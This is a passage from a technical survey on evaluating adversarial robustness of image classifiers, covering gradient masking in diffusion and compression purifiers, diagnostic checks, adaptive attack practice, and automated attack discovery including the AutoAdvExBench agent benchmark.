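*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that even attacks meant to use exact gradients often computed them incorrectly. Some averaged too few random draws. Rounding could also make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Guided purifiers steer denoising by comparing the image with the original input, so the input influences the result along many paths, but earlier code omitted the gradients along them. Computing these gradients requires second derivatives, which the software turns off by default.

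This omission matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so an attack that leaves out the guidance paths gets no meaningful gradient. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced it to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

Their main comparison shows the effects of the gradient and the scoring rule separately. It reports percent accuracy for DiffPure and GDMP (a guided purifier) on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

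| Defense | Gradient | Never wrong in ten draws | Majority of ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | Corrected | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP | Corrected | 7.03 | 16.80 |

For DiffPure, a better gradient roughly halves the score under either rule, and the majority rule more than doubles it with either gradient. Comparing the 72.27% with the 17.19% would mix the two effects. Kassis and colleagues also tested DiffPure with corrected gradients while keeping the older practice of classifying one purified copy after the attack. Its accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in earlier work.

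The "never wrong" figures are a strict test of the defense. The attack tests ten purified copies at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so it has up to 1,000 chances to find one. With 1,000 chances, a classifier with a 0.1% chance of error on each copy would fail on 63% of images. The majority-vote figures depend much less on chance, but they apply only to a system that purifies each image ten times and takes a vote. With 256 images, their standard error is about two to three percentage points.

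Researchers disagree about how to use the random draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that EOT averages gradients from purifications that need different perturbations, and they propose concentrating on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reran this method with corrected gradients. On GDMP, it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy under majority vote compared with 16.80%. On DiffPure, it was stronger under the "never wrong" rule, leaving 10.16% compared with 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the DiffPure difference to chance, but it amounts to 18 of 256 images, so their explanation isn't fully convincing. The selective method may help against some purifiers.

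They also present a theorem that they say refutes the theory behind diffusion purification. It shows that an attack with exact gradients optimizes the output of the whole purification process, including the diffusion model, which contradicts the view that the purifier is a fixed filter attackers can only try to get around. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack within a given budget will succeed, and DiffPure's 39.45% under majority vote is consistent with some real robustness.

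A different attack by Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy under majority vote to between 0% and 3.13%. It makes smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, and limits them by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm. The purifiers are therefore weak under this other threat model, but these results don't lower the estimates of robust accuracy for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

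Designers of later purifiers have started to test against this attack. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure and substantially higher accuracy for its own method. The DiffPure result supports Kassis and colleagues. The result for the new defense is weaker evidence, because its own designers ran the test and averaged gradients over 20 draws, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10.

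### Purifying by compression

Compression can also remove small perturbations, and is much faster to test. Räber and colleagues compressed and reconstructed ImageNet images before passing them to a ResNet-50. One of their compression models processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, compared with over an hour for a diffusion purifier. Most of the compression models are deterministic neural networks, so an attacker doesn't need EOT.

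One of them, Hyperprior, is a clear case of masking. With it, PGD at 4/255 did not reduce the classifier's clean accuracy of 78.7%. Replacing the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. When Räber and colleagues trained a network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

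They also withdrew a claim from their earlier work that compressing an image repeatedly improves robustness. With 50 rounds of JPEG compression, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.92% when the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it differentiated through only one.

Models that produce realistic reconstructions did better. They replace detail lost in compression with plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree. One model, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so different levels of realism can be compared directly within the same model. The table gives accuracy in percent on 5,000 images under PGD with exact gradients.

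| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

High realism is more accurate than low realism in every row, and its higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. After 400 steps at 4/255, it retains 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for low realism. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these defenses harder to attack and that masking doesn't explain the difference.

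However, their main comparisons used only ten steps of PGD, which left the high-realism model with more than half its clean accuracy. Another 390 steps removed nearly half of what remained. At ten steps, CRDR looked slightly better than an adversarially trained ResNet-50, for which they quote 33.20% at 4/255. At 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy was 19.22%, probably well below what the ResNet-50's would be, since longer attacks usually lower the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few points.

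Some masking may remain in CRDR. When Räber and colleagues applied it several times in a row, attacks that differentiated through fewer rounds worked better than attacks that differentiated through all of them. They also suspect masking at 16/255, but their comparison of two attacks there gives no reason to, because the attacks ran for different numbers of steps. Gradients from an imitation network reduced accuracy to 7.98% in 100 steps, and exact gradients reduced it to 13.93% in ten. With 100 steps, exact gradients reduced it to 2.54%.

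Räber and colleagues placed CRDR before 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench that were already robust, and it lowered the accuracy of every one by about four to six points at a perturbation size of 4/255.

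## Which tests reveal gradient masking, and when do they fail?

Most of the inflated scores described so far were discovered only when someone built a stronger attack. Designers can catch some of these errors earlier by checking whether their own results are consistent. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking, because a competent attack should rarely or never produce them.

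### Five warning signs

A one-step attack such as FGSM should not beat an iterative one such as PGD. PGD can reach any point that FGSM can, and it corrects its direction along the way. If FGSM fools the model on more images, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since anyone who has the weights can run the black-box attack too. If Square Attack or a transfer attack breaks images that PGD can't, gradient masking is probably causing PGD to fail. The resulting overestimate of robust accuracy may still be small, as on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by only two points more than APGD did.

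An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because the attacker can swap the image for one of another class. Even a budget of about half the pixel range should leave very little accuracy, because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A deterministic classifier gives that square a single label, which is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10 test images.

Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. In the earlier one-input classifier, the label is wrong for $u$ above 0.857, about 7% of the allowed range. A hundred random points would almost certainly include such a value, but PGD starting at $u=0$ never reaches one.

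Finally, a larger budget should increase the attack's success, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The ballot reader whose measured accuracy rose with the budget failed this check.

### A curve that levels off

Plotting accuracy against the budget combines two of these checks. The table gives an invented curve for a CIFAR-10 defense.

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 128/255 |
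|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 90 | 71 | 58 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At 128/255 the attacker can turn any image into the grey square, so the true robust accuracy is at most 10%, and the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least 40% of the images. If the same images survive at every budget, 50 of the 52 percentage points at 8/255 come from images on which the attack has never worked. Its failure on those images is no evidence that they are robust, so the true figure at 8/255 could be anything from 0% to 52%.

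If robust accuracy stops falling as the perturbation budget grows, the cause may be the attack's step size rather than gradient masking. Ten steps of 2/255 from the unmodified image can change a pixel value by at most 20/255, so raising the budget beyond that has no effect. Evaluators should scale the step size with the budget before attributing the result to masking.

A weak attack can also produce a curve that falls to zero. Suppose an attack succeeds only when the budget is at least twice the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Its curve falls steadily and reaches zero, but the accuracy it gives at 8/255 is the true robust accuracy at 4/255. If the true values are 45% at 4/255 and 15% at 8/255, the paper reports 45% at 8/255 instead of 15%. The other checks won't expose the error if the one-step, black-box and random attacks are even weaker.

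### The checklist's failure

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five behaviours may not cover every case of masking, but designers began to treat their absence as proof that a defense was sound. For example, *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) runs several of the checks to show that its defense "does not rely on gradient obfuscation".

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list this way and gives parametric noise injection (PNI) as a counterexample. PNI adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values, and the network learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

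Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without PNI on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step. The table gives percent accuracy at a budget of 4/255 for some of the networks.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12 | 50.94 | – |
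| Noise on weights, one strength per layer | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noise on weights, one strength per weight | 79.76 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
| Noise on layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08 | 55.12 | 42.64 |

Under plain PGD, the noise seems to add four to twelve points of robust accuracy, but with EOT, every noisy network does worse than the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues tested, including some at 2/255 and some with a transformer architecture. EOT needed several attack steps to produce the reversal in every network. With EOT and FGSM, which takes only one step, seven of the 16 still scored higher than their noise-free counterparts.

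The noise probably passes the checklist's tests because it weakens the gradients without making them useless. PGD can then miss many adversarial examples while still outperforming FGSM and black-box attacks and succeeding more often at larger budgets.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original PNI paper for the clean checklist result and didn't repeat all five checks on their own networks. Their figures do show PGD beating FGSM on every network. The difference between PGD with and without EOT shows that plain PGD overestimated robustness. Whether the noise does harm is less certain, since five restarts may give a random classifier five chances to make a mistake.

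They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but concede that it would still miss some cases of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that checklists mostly give a yes or no and don't show what is wrong with the loss surface. It proposes numerical measures of how much masking a network has.

### Plotting the loss surface

A loss-surface plot shows how the loss changes around one image. The researcher picks two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and computes the loss at

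$$x+a\,d_1+b\,d_2$$

for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. Usually $d_1$ points towards a known adversarial example and $d_2$ is a random direction at right angles to it. A smooth slope towards the adversarial example suggests that gradient steps can reach it, while spikes or flat areas suggest that they can't.

Zhang and colleagues used such plots to look for the cause of masking in Ensemble everything everywhere. The full defense had a very spiky loss surface. Reusing the same random numbers for every point made the surface much smoother, so most of the spikes came from the randomness. Averaging the loss over many random draws also revealed a stable overall shape, though small spikes remained. These results suggested EOT as a remedy.

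Reading the plots takes judgment. According to its caption, the plot without randomness shows a smooth surface and therefore that the model itself doesn't make gradients unstable. But the text mentions a significant local minimum in the same plot, and the model was also masking gradients through CrossMax.

A loss plot covers only two of the input's 3,072 dimensions, usually for a few images, and can miss detail between grid points. With 50 points across a width of 16/255, the spacing is about 0.0013. The k-Winners-Take-All defense's loss jumped several times within an input change of 0.001, and this grid could miss those jumps. A smooth plot is therefore weaker evidence against masking than a jagged plot is for it.

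### Planting an adversarial example

The tests so far check for symptoms of a weak attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead alter the defended network so that an adversarial example must exist, then check whether the attack finds it.

For each test image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed set and others on its boundary, at distance $\epsilon$ from the image.
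2. Run all the points through every layer of the network except the last, and keep the resulting internal values.
3. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network.

Every boundary point used in training is within the budget and has a different label from the image, so it is an adversarial example. If the attack finds none, it is too weak for this network. Because the earlier layers are unchanged, any masking they cause is still present. The test also rescales the new layer's weights to give logits in the original range, in case the size of the logits stopped the attack.

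Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, requiring an attack to succeed on 95% of images. Eleven failed. Others had already broken nine of those defenses, and the test led to breaks of the remaining two. For one of these, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

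The other broken defense was a detector, for which Zimmermann and colleagues run two versions of the test. The attack must find a planted example that gets past the detector in one version and one that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took account of the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

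Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so its attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the altered network always labels the unmodified image correctly. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, and random search alone found a planted example for more than 75% of images.

Training the new layer on more inner points, or moving its decision boundary closer to the boundary points, makes the test harder because the planted examples become rarer. For one defense, harder settings lowered the scores of two attacks that had left it with accuracies of 32.32% and 8.16%, while the attack that had left it with only 0.71% kept a perfect score. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. This lets designers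 tune the test until they pass, so the informative result is how far their attack outperforms random search at the final setting.

Failing the test doesn't prove that an attack's estimate of robust accuracy is badly wrong. Four of the improved attacks that broke the 13 defenses also failed, although Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that still stronger attacks exist. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so we can't tell from the study how often a sound evaluation would fail. But a low score is stronger evidence than a warning sign, because it means the attack missed adversarial examples that certainly exist. For example, the original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere passed on only 60% of inputs.

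### Measuring convergence

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures whether an attack has finished its search. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced it to monitor the attacks used in training. For an attack that has reached $x^t$ from the image $x$, it is

$$c(x^t)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^t,\;g\big\rangle=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^t-x,\;g\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla_xL(x^t,y).$$

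The value $c$ is the largest further increase in the loss that the attack could achieve if the network were linear around $x^t$. For example, consider a linear classifier with weights $(3,-2,1)$, where the loss is minus the score and $\epsilon=0.3$. At the original input, $c=0.3\times6=1.8$. After the attack lowers the first entry by 0.3, $c=0.9$, and at the worst allowed input, $c=0$.

Wang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) values, where a lower value means the attack converged better. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on the groups with lower values, so better convergence went with a stronger attack.

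A high FOSC shows that the attack should have continued, but a low value is ambiguous because FOSC is zero both at a maximum on the edge of the allowed set and wherever the gradient is zero. The classifier that rounds its inputs therefore gets a perfect value of 0 before the attack has moved. In the one-input classifier, PGD ends at $u=-1$ with a FOSC of 0, although the adversarial example is at $u=1$.

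Changes in FOSC during training can be more useful than a single value. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* tracked FOSC and a second gradient measure. In an unstable run, both changed sharply within the same epoch, while validation accuracy under ten-step PGD changed only slightly. Inspecting the loss surfaces independently supported the FOSC results, as checkpoints with overestimated accuracy tended to have jagged ones.

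### An automated detector

Talluri's tool, Auto-ART, combines several signals to screen networks for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks. It detected 11 of 12 known cases, or 92%, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 64% to 100%. The interval is wide enough that the tool could miss one case in three.

The result is also likely to be optimistic, because Talluri chose a detection threshold using the same 12 cases. All the cases were on CIFAR-10. The abstract describes the 92% as the share of flagged configurations that had masking, but the experiment measured the share of known masking cases that the tool flagged. A tool that flagged every network would score 100% on that measure. Auto-ART also flagged two of ten leaderboard models, but Talluri's only supporting evidence is their lower robustness and another of the tool's own scores.

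Talluri uses the name FOSC for the average $\ell_2$ length of the loss gradient, which differs from the quantity defined above. The tool treats values above 0.1 as a sign of masking. This measure doesn't account for the budget or the attack's position, and a network whose gradients have vanished completely would score 0 and look safe. By itself, the signal detected 75% of the known cases.

### Gradients that look meaningful

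Some designers cite the appearance of a network's gradients as evidence against gradient masking. In many robust networks, following the gradient towards "cat" adds ears or fur to the image, whereas in ordinary networks it adds what looks like noise. *Ensemble everything everywhere* relies partly on this argument.

Zhang and colleagues object that although robust networks often have interpretable gradients, a network with interpretable gradients need not be robust. For example, a linear classifier could use the average cat image minus the average dog image as its weights, with its boundary halfway between the two averages. Its gradient would show how cats differ from dogs, and nothing would mask it. But if the two averages differ by 0.04 in every pixel value, changing each value by 0.02, or about 5/255, moves the average cat to the boundary, so the classifier fails at 8/255.

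Interpretable pictures don't rule out masking either. They usually come from an attack with no limit on the perturbation, which can take many large steps and follows the overall shape of the loss surface. Small spikes in the loss may therefore hardly affect it, whereas an attack limited to 8/255 has to search among them.

### How authors now argue from the signs

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) use the warning signs to argue that an odd result isn't due to masking. They attacked EMS-YOLO, an object detector whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced its mean average precision, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, from 0.528 to 0.042, but removed only 29% of its detections. Nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong. A hundred steps of APGD removed 89% of detections but left a slightly higher score of 0.056.

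Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles obfuscated gradients, since the stronger attack did less damage to precision. They give three reasons to think that the gradients are informative:

- Perturbations computed on other detectors had almost no effect, so transfer attacks didn't beat white-box ones. But transfer often fails between dissimilar networks, and Kang and Baek didn't test attacks that query the detector.
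- Adding a term aimed at the pulsing units increased the loss of precision from 92.0% to 94.4% on EMS-YOLO and had almost no effect on three other detectors. The gain is worth about 0.013 in precision, less than the 0.03 by which the unattacked score varies between runs. Even if it is real, PNI's gradients were informative too, and PGD still overestimated its robustness.
- More PGD steps removed more detections. This shows that the attack was making progress, but also that ten steps were too few.

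Kang and Baek's results also contain a warning sign of gradient masking that these arguments don't cover. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of detections at a perturbation budget of 2/255, 72.2% at 4/255 and 29.0% at 8/255. The attack is designed to reduce the detector's total confidence, so it should remove at least about as many detections with a larger budget. Masking could explain the drop, but the step size also grew with the budget, so the attack may have overshot. In either case, some of the boxes survived because the attack was weak. Kang and Baek leave query attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

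## What must an adaptive evaluation include?

Warning signs and planted examples can show that an attack is too weak, but to find a better one, an evaluator has to design attacks after the defense is complete, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know. Carlini and colleagues published a guide to such evaluations in 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues added thirteen worked examples a year later. The guide includes a long checklist, which Carlini and colleagues call neither necessary nor sufficient. Some useless defenses probably satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses then known, does not satisfy them all.

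An invented CIFAR-10 defense illustrates the steps. It rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels, then classifies the result with a network that adds fresh random noise to its internal values. Its designers report 60% accuracy against BPDA at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They chose BPDA because it had broken an earlier defense that also made pixel values discrete.

### Fixing the defense and the claim

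The evaluator first freezes the defense. If the designers change it after seeing an attack, that attack is no longer adapted to it, and the evaluation has to start again. For the invented defense, the evaluator saves the network's weights, the 16 levels and the strength of the noise, and decides that a single draw of the noise determines the label, not a majority vote.

The evaluation must next state a claim that an experiment could contradict. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The designers of the invented defense might claim at least 60% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, averaged over fresh noise. This claim would cover any attacker who knows everything except the noise draw, changes each value by at most 8/255 and gets one attempt per image. Anyone could refute it by publishing perturbed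 versions of the 10,000 images, all within the budget, on which the average accuracy is clearly below 60%.

### Deciding what to attack

The evaluator must identify which component of a defense stops existing attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing components and attacking what remains. They also suggest fixing the defense's randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, it has a fault unrelated to randomness. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate falls.

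The invented defense rounds pixel values to levels 17/255 apart, so a value rounds to a different level only when it is more than 8.5/255 from its current one. Of the 256 possible pixel values, 240 are close enough to a threshold to cross it within the budget, each in one direction only. A crossing changes the network's input by 17/255, about twice the budget. Because the rounding limits the attacker's choices but doesn't remove the perturbation, the evaluator should expect a good attack to get through it, though the noise needs a separate countermeasure.

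Tramèr and colleagues group the methods that worked in their thirteen attacks under six themes. The table shows how many defenses they assign to each theme.

| Theme | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defense or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the important parts and target them | 6 |
| Change the attack's objective if that makes it simpler | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher loss means a stronger attack | 5 |
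| Try different methods of optimizing the loss | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

No theme applies to more than seven of the thirteen defenses, which supports their view that no single strategy would have been enough. They put simplicity above all six themes. Their attacks start as close as possible to plain gradient steps on one loss, and they add complications only when the simple version fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

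An attacker can change the objective by picking a natural image from another class and perturbing the original until its activations at some inner layer match those of the chosen image. This works well against detectors that use those activations, because the perturbed image's activations then resemble a natural image's.

The first two themes, attacking everything and attacking only some parts, are compatible because the evaluator may compute perturbations on any simplified version of the defense that helps, but always has to test them on the complete defense. For the invented defense, the evaluator keeps the rounding and the noise in the forward pass, replaces the rounding with the identity in the backward pass, and averages gradients over several draws of the noise.

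The logit margin averaged over draws is not a consistent loss, because a perturbation with a higher average can fool the classifier less often. Suppose perturbation A gives a margin of 10 on 30% of draws and $-1$ on the rest, and perturbation B always gives 0.5. A averages 2.3 but fools the classifier on only 30% of draws, while B fools it on every draw. The evaluator therefore caps each draw's margin at 0.5, much as Carlini and Wagner capped theirs, which lowers A's average to $-0.55$ and leaves B's at 0.5.

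### Tuning, combining and publishing

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds more often. With perturbations bounded by 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starts.

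Doubling one setting at a time can mislead, because the settings interact. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for the invented defense.

| Draws per step | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58 | 57 |
| 40 | 33 | 26 | 24 |
| 80 | 33 | 25 | 24 |

With one draw per step, doubling the number of steps twice lowers accuracy by only three points, to 57%, so the attack seems to have nearly converged. With 40 draws per step, accuracy falls to 24%. Steps based on one draw are noisy and partly cancel out, which is a particular problem here because some values must move by 7.5/255 before their rounded value changes. The evaluator uses 40 draws, then tries 800 steps and more restarts before accepting the 24% figure.

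The evaluator next uses gradient-free and transfer attacks to check the gradients, since another attack much like PGD would add little. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks often need more than 100,000 queries and most often fail because the model is randomized. The evaluator of the invented defense therefore fixes the noise while Square Attack searches, then tests the resulting images with fresh noise. For the transfer attack, the evaluator trains the same network without rounding or noise, finds perturbations that make it confidently wrong, and tries them on the defense. Carlini and colleagues also suggest using an adversarially trained network, or several networks at once, as the source.

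The evaluator keeps the most damaging perturbation for each image. If the classifier is randomized, the evaluator needs to choose that perturbation using one set of random draws and score it using another. Suppose an image has 20 candidate perturbations and the classifier is right on 60% of draws for each. If the evaluator tests each candidate on ten draws and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score will average about 31%. Testing that perturbation again on fresh draws gives an estimate that averages 60%.

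Finally, the designers publish the code, the exact model they tested, the attack settings and the adversarial images. Missing code and models have delayed many checks of published defenses. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied defense papers with public code but could run the code from only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to include a one-line script that classifies a single image with the full defense.

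### Why a borrowed attack isn't adaptive

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defense it faces. The designers of the invented defense used an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defense with rounding but no noise. The attack handled the rounding but took only one draw per step, since the earlier defense had no noise to average over. Against the new defense it was only a standard attack, because it didn't average over the added noise.

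Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake to be common. They suspect that earlier attack papers contributed to it, because those papers usually presented only the final, successful attack, which readers could copy without learning the reasoning or the failed attempts that led to it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe their failed attempts too.

Existing attacks are still worth running first. Carlini and colleagues say that these attacks, unmodified, have defeated many defenses, and such a success is as valid as any other. If an existing attack fails, however, that is only weak evidence that the defense is robust.

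The same objection applies to the attack a designer used in adversarial training. Even if it was the strongest known attack before training, it probably no longer is, because training has tuned the network against it.

### When can an evaluator stop?

A failed attack does not prove that an input is robust, however many points it checks. An attack with 10,000 steps and 100 restarts computes the network's output and gradient at a million points. A different network could have the same outputs and gradients at all of them but misclassify an image in between, and the attack would run identically on both. To rule out such an image, an evaluator needs to know something about how the network behaves between the points.

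A critic can stop attacking a defense once its robustness claim has failed. Tramèr and colleagues say they were only trying to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, not to reduce every defense's robust accuracy to 0%.

Designers have no such natural end point. Carlini and colleagues want them to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as it takes to find the best attack, which is a good attitude but not a stopping rule. A reasonable one is to stop when all of these hold:

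- Doubling the steps, restarts and random draws, together as well as separately, no longer changes the result by more than the sampling error.
- Gradient-free and transfer attacks break almost no image that the white-box attack misses.
- The attack finds planted adversarial examples in the defended network.
- The evaluator has tried a remedy for every component that could plausibly be blocking the attack.

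The last condition depends most on judgment, but it is easier to meet than it used to be because the necessary tools already exist. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of their re-evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) describe breaking a defense as mainly an exercise in applying known techniques rigorously until one works or all have failed. They add that a defense built from ideas that have failed before needs strong evidence. The invented defense, which combines rounding with noise, would need that level of evidence, while a new variant of plain adversarial training could reasonably need less.

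Even then, the designers can claim only that accuracy was 24% under the strongest attack they could find. An outside team should also attack the defense, since designers who have spent months on it want it to work. Few outside teams do this. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Attacks need checking too

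If every perturbation obeys the threat model, empirical robust accuracy can err only by being too high. An attack that violates the threat model can make it too low. This happened in the first version of the re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, whose code let some perturbations exceed the budget of 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two designers, found the error.

The faulty attack reduced accuracy to 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. The corrected figures are about 11% and 14%. The results up to and including the EOT stage are the same in both versions, so the error presumably affected only the last stages, which refined and restarted the perturbations. The conclusion still holds, because the corrected accuracies are far below the 62% and 48%, approximately, that the designers found in their own tests. But the first version's claim of a success rate above 99% on CIFAR-100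 was wrong.

An attack with several stages can easily exceed its perturbation budget. If the budget is 8/255 and the second stage measures it from the first stage's output instead of the original image, the total change can reach 16/255. Stating the budget in the paper doesn't reveal this error, and neither does a check that reuses the faulty code.

Zhang and colleagues now use a separate verification script. Such a script should share no code with the attack. It loads the saved adversarial images and the originals, computes the largest change to any value, confirms that every value lies in the valid range, and runs the complete defense with fresh randomness. It uses saved images because saving can round values to whole colour levels, which can undo a perturbation or push it slightly over the limit.

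An attack can also fail because of a programming error, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new attack on defenses that others have already broken, and on models that the evaluator has built to be weak. If the attack can't break those, its failure against a new defense isn't evidence that the defense is robust.

### How many images are enough?

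A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ images carries a sampling error. The usual 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way on 100 images, 3 points on 1,000 and 1 point on 10,000. If one defense scores 50% on 100 images and another scores 45% on a different 100, the difference is too small to show that the first is more robust.

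A small sample is often enough to refute a claim. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the corrected robust accuracy of Ensemble everything everywhere is about 11%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 19%, far below the 62% under AutoAttack. Repeating the attack on the same images doesn't narrow this interval much. Zhang and colleagues' first version reported 3.5% ± 0.8, where 0.8 is the standard deviation over ten runs. This doesn't include the standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of 100 images.

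Evaluators can save computation by tuning the attack on a few hundred test images and running the final version on all 10,000. They may tune it on the same images they report results on, because an attacker could do the same. A weak attack usually causes more error than sampling does. The confidence interval only shows how the result would vary with other images under the same attack, so a score of 60% ± 1 can still be 40 points too high if the attack is weak.

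### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They observed that most adaptive attacks recombine the same building blocks, so they wrote a program to search over the combinations.

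The program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, and tries BPDA wherever possible, using either the identity or a small network trained to imitate the layer. It then chooses among eight basic attacks, several losses and settings such as the number of EOT draws. To save time, it tests many candidates on a few images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this on twice as many images. After finding one good attack, it searches for another that works on the images where the first failed.

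Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defenses. The program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. This shows that a program can tailor an attack to a defense it hasn't seen, if the right pieces are in its library. Yao and colleagues say that inventing new pieces still takes an expert.

Language-model agents might supply the missing parts of an adaptive evaluation. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defense's code and 1,000 images, which the agent must perturb within the usual budget. An attack succeeds if it pushes accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 from a Google self-study course by Nicholas Carlini and Alex Kurakin, who rewrote published defenses to make them easy to analyze.

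The agent works in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 real defenses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first version, got through each stage.

| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Run a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

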